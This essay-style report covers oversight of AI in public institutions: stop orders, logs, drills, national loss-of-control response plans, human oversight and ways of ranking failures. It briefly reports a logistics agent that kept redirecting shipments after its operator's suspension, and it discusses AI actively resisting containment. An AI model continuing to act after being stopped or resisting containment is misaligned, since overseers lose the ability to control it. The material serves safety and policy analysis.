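A stop order protects people only if someone has the authority to give it. Carlucci and colleagues used public documents to model a typical AI company whose coding agents can change the company's own software. The documents named someone who could expand a system's use, but no one who could reduce it or who could pause or restrict the agents. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that companies may have assigned these powers internally, but outsiders cannot check.

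A public institution can avoid this gap by publishing which post holds the power to stop a system and who takes over at night. It should also protect that person from punishment for using the power in good faith.

An order to stop also has to leave the service in a safe state. Stopping the wildfire tool is easy if the manager has a paper map of the zones. An agent stopped halfway through moving 12 ambulances could leave a district without cover, so the stop procedure might send every free crew back to its home station.

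An order may also fail to reach every part of the system, as with the military logistics agent that kept redirecting shipments after its operator had suspended the main system. Expiring permissions would reduce this risk. If an agent's permission lapsed after 15 minutes unless a person renewed it, the agent would stop even if nobody knew it was running. However, staff may start renewing permissions without checking them.

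People can also be too slow to notice that they need to give the order. The public material that Carlucci and colleagues studied describes monitoring with a 30-minute delay. An agent that makes a change every 10 seconds would make 180 changes in that time. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* recommends automatic circuit-breakers for accidental loss of control, similar to the rules that halt trading when a stock market falls too fast. A breaker that suspended this agent after 20 changes would act within three and a half minutes. It might also trip during a real disaster, when many rapid changes are necessary, so a supervisor must be able to reset it quickly.

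### Logs that somebody else can read

An independent log helps people discover errors and misuse that nobody noticed at the time. In the wildfire example, it should record the tool's version, the data it used, the zones it proposed, what the manager changed and how long the manager spent on the decision. An inquiry could then find out whether the tool left out Zone 12 or the manager removed it.

The log should be stored where neither the supplier nor the institution can alter it, and people harmed by a decision need a way to obtain the log. The Horizon defendants lacked this access for years. Somebody also has to read the log, since recording the Sedgwick police chief's searches did not stop them.

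Reading a random sample of decisions is a good way to find common faults but a poor way to find rare ones. If a fault affects 1% of decisions, an inspector who reads 200 of them has an 87% chance of seeing it at least once (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰). If it affects 1 in 10,000, the chance is only 2%. So inspectors also need to follow up complaints and examine unusual cases, such as very quick approvals.

Logs cannot prevent the first harm, but they can help people correct mistakes afterwards. They are most useful in courts, where a correction can still free a prisoner, and least useful against a mistaken missile launch, which cannot be undone.

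### Practising without the AI

A plan for working without AI may not work in practice. If an emergency call centre receives 60 calls an hour and its staff can handle only 45 without AI, the queue grows by 15 an hour and reaches 60 callers after four hours. A 20-minute test could miss the problem because only five callers would be waiting by the end. Managers can discover it by having staff work a full simulated shift without the AI.

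Drills also preserve skills. A few years after the AI arrives, many staff will be newer hires who have never done the job without it. A drill shows which tasks they cannot do without the AI, while there is still time to train them.

An institution with a good fallback can also stop a system it suspects is faulty sooner. Stopping is worthwhile once the probability of a dangerous fault exceeds *F* / (*F* + *M*), where *F* is the harm of a needless stop and *M* is the harm of letting a faulty system run. If *M* is nine times *F*, the threshold is 10%. If drills and backup equipment reduce *F* by 90%, the threshold falls to about 1%, so a manager can stop the system on a faint suspicion.

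*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* makes a similar argument for whole countries. Leaders will be more willing to shut down networks in an emergency if food, medicine and power supplies can withstand the shutdown. This preparation is worthwhile even if the extreme AI scenarios never happen, because storms and cyberattacks also cut off power. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) also argues for resilience, because damaging AI incidents may become persistent.

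### Emergencies beyond one institution

A faulty model could affect many institutions at once, and no single manager could stop it everywhere. Governments have begun to prepare for this. China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise at the research organisation RAND in which participants played senior US security officials responding to an AI crisis.

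*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), another RAND study, found no clear thresholds for when loss of control should trigger an emergency response. It also found that detection relies on AI developers' own tests and monitoring, with little independent validation. It recommends that governments agree on a definition of loss of control, consider mandatory incident reporting and protect whistleblowers, and that developers write escalation plans and practise them regularly.

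*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* covers how to respond once loss of control is detected. Responders first contain the AI by cutting it off from the computers, networks or power it needs. They then remove the threat before restoring those services, because otherwise the incident could start again. For accidental loss of control, this may only require disconnecting systems that are causing each other's mistakes. If an AI is actively resisting, the paper proposes that officials authorise measures step by step as the danger grows.

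At the top of this scale, governments would shut down power and other critical infrastructure, accepting catastrophic damage to prevent human extinction. Losing power could cut off life support, according to the paper. Acting on a false alarm would itself cause a disaster, so a government would need far stronger evidence to take this step than a manager would need to suspend one agent.

The paper deliberately leaves out how people detect and verify an incident. That limits its usefulness, because detection was the slow part in the 2026 incidents. Better monitoring and reporting would probably help governments more now than plans for shutting down the power grid.

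Courts and emergency services also need a plan for dealing with decisions they have already made using a faulty system. If a court discovers in September that its bail software has been wrong since March, switching it off doesn't help the people already in jail. Someone has to find every affected defendant and arrange new hearings.

### Whether the human in the loop only takes the blame

Many of these safeguards depend on a person who watches the system and can overrule it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that this person may become a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, the operator nearest an automated system can take the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the manufacturer and the organisation. An example is the US Army officer who faced a reprimand for not aborting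 a Patriot interceptor in time.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the legal and technology scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to do the oversight that such policies expect of them. He also argues that the promise of human oversight makes governments more willing to adopt flawed software. Before an agency introduces an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one at all and to show that the planned oversight works.

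Defenders of human oversight reply that institutions can design it well and test it. An agency could plant wrong outputs among the real ones and count how many its reviewers catch. If reviewers missed 10% of errors, they would have less than a 5% chance of catching all 29 of 29 planted errors (0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047). Catching all 29 would be good evidence that they miss fewer than one in ten. An agency can also compare people working with the software to people working without it, as researchers did in the Dane County bail trial.

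Reviewers may do better in tests with planted errors than in real work, because they may concentrate harder if they know they are being tested and the planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones. Regulators would also have to decide what counts as passing. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that it is still difficult to define when oversight is "effective" or when overseers understand a system well enough.

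Green is right to criticize rules that only require a person to be present. Article 14 of the EU AI Act is better because it lists what that person must be able to do, but it does not specify how many errors they must catch. A supplier could warn users about automation bias in a training video and claim to have complied. Regulators could close much of this gap by requiring test results for each use and setting a minimum score.

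If reviewers fail the test, the agency should give them more time, narrow what the system does or withdraw it. Blaming the reviewers would repeat the problem that Elish describes. Some jobs may be impossible to oversee this way, because no amount of training lets a person check a decision faster than they can understand it. The people accountable for such a system then have to control it beforehand, by deciding what it may do and whether to use it.

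## What makes one failure more serious than another

Institutions cannot prevent every failure, so governments have to decide which to work on first. A nuclear regulator and a bail court, for example, may need the same few specialists to test their software. To choose between them, a government has to compare a small chance of a radiation leak with months of wrongful detention.

### Seven measures

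The United Nations guide *The Corporate Responsibility to Respect Human Rights* (2012) measures the severity of a harm by how grave it is, how many people it affects, and how fully those people can be restored to their earlier position. The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026), voluntary guidance on assessing AI systems, uses the same measures. Both treat probability separately, and the UN guide gives it less weight than severity.

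Loss of control is also more serious when people can't detect it early enough to intervene and limit the harm. A failure is worse if it spreads to other systems, as when a power cut stops a hospital's equipment. Stix and colleagues recommend looking in advance for such chains of failures, including those that run through systems without AI. A failure is also worse if it damages the courts, regulators or inquiries that would otherwise put it right.

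The table below compares a serious case of each of five failures, leaving aside how likely they are.

| | Wrongful detention through a risk score | Mistaken air strike | Mistaken nuclear launch | Reactor release | Failed public warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number harmed | One per error, perhaps thousands per tool | A few to hundreds | Thousands to hundreds of millions | Few early deaths, but sometimes over 100,000 people displaced | None to thousands |
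| Gravity | Lost liberty, often a lost job or home | Death and injury | Death, injury and ruined cities | Illness, displacement and some deaths | Death and injury |
| Reversibility | A court can free people but not give back the time | None for the dead | None for the dead | Land can recover over decades | None for the dead |
| Time to intervene | Days to months | Minutes to weeks before the strike | Minutes | Often hours or days | Seconds to days |
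| Ease of detection | Very hard | The damage is obvious, but the cause may not be | The explosion is obvious, but the false alarm before it is not | Usually easy with radiation monitors | Easy afterwards, hard beforehand |
| Spread to other systems | Every court that uses the tool | Retaliation | Retaliation, famine and collapse of trade | Power supply, farming and neighbouring countries | Rescue services and hospitals |
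| Damage to correction | Severe, because the court itself is at fault | The armed forces may withhold evidence | Could destroy governments and courts | People may stop trusting the regulator | People may ignore the next warning |

A mistaken nuclear launch is the worst case on most measures. Maas and colleagues call an event a global catastrophe if it kills at least a million people across several regions within a few years, and only a nuclear launch could plausibly do that. A wrongful detention harms the fewest people at a time, but it is the hardest to notice, since a defendant jailed because of a risk score gets no chance to prove it wrong.

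The number of people a failure harms depends on whether indirect harm is counted. Japanese authorities have linked more than 2,000 deaths in Fukushima prefecture to the stress and disruption of the 2011 disaster, including the evacuation, but only one to radiation.

Scoring each measure from 1 to 5 and adding up the results would understate the worst failures, because a five-point scale cannot represent the difference between a thousand victims and a hundred million. A widely used bail tool that jails the wrong people could score 25 and a nuclear war 31, which would make the war look only about a quarter worse. People therefore have to argue about which measures matter most, and they have proposed at least three priorities.

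### Extreme harm at low probability

One view is that governments should first prevent the failures that would be extreme and irreversible, even if they are unlikely:

1. How much a possible failure matters depends on its expected harm, which is its probability multiplied by the harm it would do.
2. A few failures could kill so many people that their expected harm is large even at a low probability.
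3. Nobody could undo such a failure, and there might be no second chance to learn from it.
4. Governments should therefore work on these failures first.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) writes expected harm as

E[*L*] = P(*E*) × E[*L* | *E*]

where *E* is the event, *L* is the loss, and the last term is the average loss if the event happens. Suppose that a mistaken nuclear launch would start a war that kills 100 million people, and that the chance of this is 1 in 100,000 each year. The expected harm is then 1,000 deaths a year. By this measure the launch is more serious than a faulty warning system that is certain to kill 300 people every year, although there is a 99.9% chance that the launch will not happen in the next century.

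The result depends entirely on the guessed probability.

| Guessed chance of the war each year | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 100 |
| 1 in 10 million | 10 |

Below 3 in a million, the order reverses and the warning system becomes the more serious problem. History offers little help in choosing between these rows. Two or more countries have had nuclear weapons for 77 years without a nuclear war. Even if the chance of such a war were 3.8% a year, the world would have had a 5% chance of avoiding one for that long. The record is therefore evidence against probabilities higher than that, but it hardly helps to choose between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10 million.

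The annual chance that a false alarm leads to war depends on how often serious false alarms happen and how likely each one is to start a war. If one happens every decade, and 1 in 10,000 leads to war, the annual chance is 1 in 100,000. Historians can count at least some false alarms, but nobody knows whether the second figure is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100. For a war that would kill 100 million people, that difference changes the expected deaths from 1,000 a year to 100,000.

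Estimates of the chance that AI itself causes human extinction are even less certain. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put it above 10% within the next decade, according to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, another prominent safety researcher, sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control very soon. The philosopher Toby Ord's 2020 estimate was about 10% by 2100, and users of the forecasting site Metaculus put it at about 3%, according to *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025).

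Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that estimates of the risk of human extinction from AI have no sound basis. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, and astronomers can estimate the risk of a large asteroid impact from many small ones. Extinction caused by AI has no comparable record, and there is no reliable theory from which to estimate its risk. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median estimate of the risk by 2100 was 3% among AI experts but 0.38% among people with a strong record of forecasting other events.

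A good forecasting record does not settle whom to believe. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster who is perfect except for never giving any event less than a 1% chance. Under one common scoring rule, it would take roughly 100 million forecasts to expose this fault. When they republished the essay containing this example more than two years later, as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, they found the newer estimates no more rigorous. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute makes a related objection in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, saying that scientific claims have to be falsifiable.

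Agreement between forecasters does not solve the problem. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models the same question. Their median answer was 10%, with most between 3.5% and 15.8%, whereas AI researchers had given answers from 0% to 100%. The models probably learned from much of the same writing about AI risk, so their answers are closer to a single opinion than to 241 independent ones.

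Those who take the danger seriously reply that some evidence cannot be gathered safely. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) points out that nobody should test the extinction hypothesis by experiment unless they are already confident it is false. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares the problem to the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after engineers had warned against the launch. The engineers had no large trials to draw on, but managers still had to decide whether to launch.

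*Big Bang, Low Bar* also considers an objection known as Pascal's mugging, which holds that if tiny probabilities count, anyone could block almost any activity by claiming that it might cause a large enough disaster. The paper answers that the probabilities people claim for AI are far from tiny. That answer depends on the claimed probabilities being sound, and Narayanan and Kapoor dispute them.

The critics are right that a guessed probability cannot support a precise ranking, but a government without a good estimate should not treat the danger as zero, because the probability may be high. The case for putting extreme harm first is much stronger for nuclear weapons than for AI extinction, because the weapons exist and warning systems have already given false alarms. Gulf News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* reports that RAND concluded AI could not "at present" cause the use of nuclear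 weapons because of strict safeguards, but that this could change if governments built AI into the decision process.

Deciding where to spend money requires knowing how much harm each safeguard would prevent, as well as how serious each danger is. Suppose a new safeguard would reduce the 1-in-100,000 risk of war by a tenth, saving 100 expected lives a year. If the same money could halve the 300 deaths from the faulty warning system, it would save 150.

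### Rights that numbers cannot outweigh

Expected harm adds up losses across different people, so it can justify sacrificing a few of them. Suppose a stricter bail threshold would jail 100 harmless people for a month each and prevent one murder. The victim might have lived another 40 years, or 480 months, so 100 months in jail look like a good exchange. Defenders of individual rights reject this reasoning:

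1. Each person has some rights that a government may not violate in order to benefit others.
2. Freedom from arbitrary detention and arbitrary killing are among those rights.
3. A government may therefore not accept such violations as the price of reducing other harm, however large the numbers.

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin called rights "trumps" over the general welfare. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court applied a similar principle in 2006, when it struck down a law that let the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner. The judges held that the state would be treating the innocent passengers as mere objects if it shot down the plane, even to save more people on the ground.

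International law only partly supports the argument. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights lets a government derogate from (suspend or limit) some rights during an officially proclaimed emergency that threatens the life of the nation, but only as far as the situation strictly requires. The government may never derogate from others, including the right to life, freedom of thought, and the bans on torture and slavery.

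The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights does not list liberty and fair trial among the rights that governments may never suspend. But in 2001 the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the treaty, concluded that no emergency can justify arbitrary detention and that courts must keep the power to decide without delay whether a detention is lawful. After a major attack, a government could probably hold suspects for longer than usual, but it could not lawfully jail them on the basis of an AI system's score that no court may examine. The United Nations guide lists arbitrary and prolonged detention among gross human rights abuses, alongside torture and genocide.

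Even under the right to life, the number of deaths can matter to some extent. The treaty forbids arbitrary killing, and during a war the laws of war largely determine what counts as arbitrary. Those laws allow some civilian deaths, within the limit that military lawyers check before a strike.

The argument is also harder to apply when there are rights on both sides. In 2008 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Russia had violated the right to life by failing to protect residents of Tyrnauz from deadly mudslides, partly because officials had not warned them. A failed warning can therefore violate rights, as a wrongful detention can. A government that cannot prevent both has to consider how many people are in danger and how badly they could suffer, as the UN guide also recommends.

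The rights argument works best as a limit on what officials may deliberately do to people. For example, officials must not keep an unfair bail tool in order to save money for nuclear safety. The argument is much less useful for deciding which of two accidents to prevent first.

### Frequent harm that nobody notices

Others would begin with less dramatic failures:

1. Some failures already happen often, so nobody has to guess whether they are possible.
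2. Many go unnoticed, so the harm continues and accumulates.
3. They also weaken the people and institutions that correct other failures.
4. Governments should therefore work on them first.

A failure does more harm the longer it goes unnoticed. If a bail tool wrongly jails 200 people a year, it will have harmed about 17 people if the fault is found after a month, but 4,000 if finding it takes 20 years, as it did with the Post Office's Horizon software. Over that time, judges may also get used to the tool and lose some of the skill they need to recognise its mistakes.

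The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus holds a version of this view. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), he writes that AI is already doing harm and that a constant focus on the end of the world has made things worse. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) explains how the possibility of extinction can make every other problem seem insignificant. It cites the $336 million that the funder Open Philanthropy has directed to AI safety research. Some of that research could also help courts, since a method for detecting a deceptive model might also expose a faulty one.

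Frequent, small harms might also lead to a catastrophe. Ord defines an existential catastrophe as a single decisive event. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) argues that smaller harms could instead accumulate until they pass a critical threshold. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how people could permanently lose their influence over society without any AI system rebelling.

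Kulveit and colleagues point out that governments need people. Citizens pay taxes, serve as soldiers and staff government offices, so even a dictator has some reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content. States funded by oil revenue depend less on their citizens and tend to respond less to them. If AI did most of the work, every government could become more like an oil state. People as a whole could lose influence even if each AI system did exactly what its owner asked.

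Attempts to repair the damage could make people more dependent. If a government taxed AI companies to give every unemployed citizen an income, people could buy food, but they would rely on a state that no longer needs them. AI might also draft and interpret laws so complicated that nobody could understand their rights without asking an AI system. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent gradual disempowerment. They suggest tracking warning signs such as the complexity of legislation and the role of AI in courts and security forces.

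Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that this theory has a serious weakness because it includes feedback that makes the problem worse but leaves out feedback that would slow it down, such as protest, political conflict and changes of opinion. Events in 2026 give this criticism some support. The L.A. Times reports that AI company employees publicly called for a slowdown, California's governor signed new AI laws, and Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to ban superintelligent AI until a regulator had set safety rules. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that countries and companies that hold back will lose out to those that don't. Neither side can yet show which pressure is stronger.

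The existential version of the theory is therefore speculative. Stix and colleagues left human disempowerment out of their scenarios because it is so uncertain. Chin and colleagues add that people can lose control at a lower level while keeping it at a higher one. For example, a court might stop checking its bail scores while parliament could still ban them.

There is better evidence, including the Horizon convictions, for the more modest claim that hidden errors weaken the institutions that correct them. But supporters of this view also rely partly on guesswork, because nobody knows how often unnoticed failures happen. Frequent failures also give people many chances to learn, provided somebody looks for them. An audit of 1,000 past bail decisions could reveal a bad tool, but no audit could repair the damage from a nuclear war.

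### Accidents in complex systems

Ranking failures one at a time can miss the danger that several will happen together. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the Three Mile Island accident, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that serious accidents of this kind are inevitable in some systems because they are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, parts affect each other in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot easily see. In a tightly coupled system, each step quickly causes the next, leaving little chance to pause or find a substitute.

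Safety devices add parts to a system, so they can also cause accidents. The political scientist Scott Sagan describes an example from the Cuban missile crisis in his 1993 book *The Limits of Safety*. A guard at a base in Minnesota shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring turned the alarm into the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. Somebody drove onto the runway and stopped them in time.

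Perrow saw no good way to organise such systems. As *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) summarises it, central control makes an organisation simpler but ties its parts more tightly together, while dispersed control does the opposite. Matthijs Maas applied Perrow's theory to AI in 2018. According to *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), he thought AI systems were prone to normal accidents because they are opaque and interact quickly, their designers have competing goals, and developers are racing each other.

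AI could also speed up communication between slow institutions. When a clerk had to send a court's risk report to the jail by post, a lawyer had days to find a mistake. If software sends the report to the jail, the police and a housing agency within seconds, all three may act on a mistake before anyone checks the report.

Critics think Perrow was too pessimistic. Todd LaPorte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and others studied organisations such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which run dangerous technology with few accidents. *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (Dietterich, 2018) draws on their work and argues that people and AI together must function as a "high-reliability organization" wherever an error could be catastrophic. Staff in these organisations treat small mistakes as warnings and let the person with the most expertise decide in a crisis,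 whatever their rank.

Sagan compared both theories with the safety record of US nuclear weapons and found more support for Perrow, since even a disciplined military had many close calls. The sociologist Andrew Hopkins objected that Perrow never defined complexity and coupling well enough to measure them, and that the theory explains very few accidents. Perrow conceded part of this in 1999, when he classed Bhopal, Chernobyl and the Challenger explosion as management failures, not normal accidents.

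Perrow concluded that societies should abandon nuclear weapons and nuclear power. Engineers who follow Leveson favour redesigning the system, which is less drastic. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) notes that designers would usually have removed a dangerous behaviour if they had foreseen it. Redesign is the better approach for most institutions, because they can loosen a connection between parts of a system without giving up the whole technology. For example, the jail could wait a day before acting on a score.

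### How one failure makes another worse

In 2005, New Orleans suffered a combination of failures that did not involve AI. After Hurricane Katrina flooded the city, officials moved more than 6,000 prisoners from its jail to prisons across Louisiana. Many were awaiting trial on minor charges. The city's public defenders' office got most of its money from traffic fines, which stopped when residents left, so it laid off most of its lawyers. People stayed locked up for months without seeing a lawyer. Few disaster planners would have foreseen that losing revenue from traffic fines could keep people in prison.

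Emergency powers can make a combination of failures worse. Suppose that in an ordinary month police wrongly detain 20 people, and courts free 90% of them within a week, leaving two in jail. After a reactor release, the government gives the police wider powers, and software helps them pick out people who might be looting the evacuated area. They now wrongly detain 200 people. The courts have lost staff and records, so they can review only 50 of the cases. They free 45 people, leaving 155 in jail. Because the courts review fewer cases, a tenfold rise in wrongful detentions leaves almost eighty times as many people wrongly in jail.

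The harm can then spread back to civil defence. If people hear that the police are jailing innocent residents at checkpoints, some will avoid the official evacuation routes or ignore the next order to leave. When courts cannot meet, deliberate abuse also becomes easier for a government that wants to keep its emergency powers.

One precaution is to give courts a fallback, as other essential services have. A government could arrange in advance for judges from another region to hear detention cases by telephone or on paper, and its emergency powers could expire automatically if the courts cannot review how officials use them.

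### When social order is at risk

Social order exists when most people follow shared rules because they expect others to do the same, and take disputes to institutions instead of settling them by force. Quiet streets are not enough, because a government can also produce them through fear. Kulveit and colleagues note that even basic tasks such as collecting taxes and keeping order depend on widespread voluntary compliance.

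A single failure rarely threatens social order. After a wrongful conviction, for example, people can appeal, complain to a newspaper or vote for a new government. Social order is at risk when several of these remedies fail together and people stop expecting any of them to work. Early signs would include witnesses who refuse to appear in court, residents who ignore warnings from every official source, and losing parties who no longer accept judgments or election results.

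Officials can also overestimate the danger. Disaster researchers have repeatedly found that most people help each other after a disaster and that looting and panic are less common than officials expect. Two days after Hurricane Katrina, the mayor of New Orleans ordered about 1,500 police officers to leave search and rescue and deal with looting. Some looting was real, but many of the worst reports of murder and rape were false. Software that summarised social media posts for a mayor could spread such rumours much faster unless somebody checked them.

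Jedlička argues that the most serious disruption may come from how people react to the expected arrival of very advanced AI, even if it never arrives. A bank can fail because its customers believe it will and withdraw their money. Similarly, people who believe that software already decides every case may stop taking their disputes to court, even where judges still read every file.
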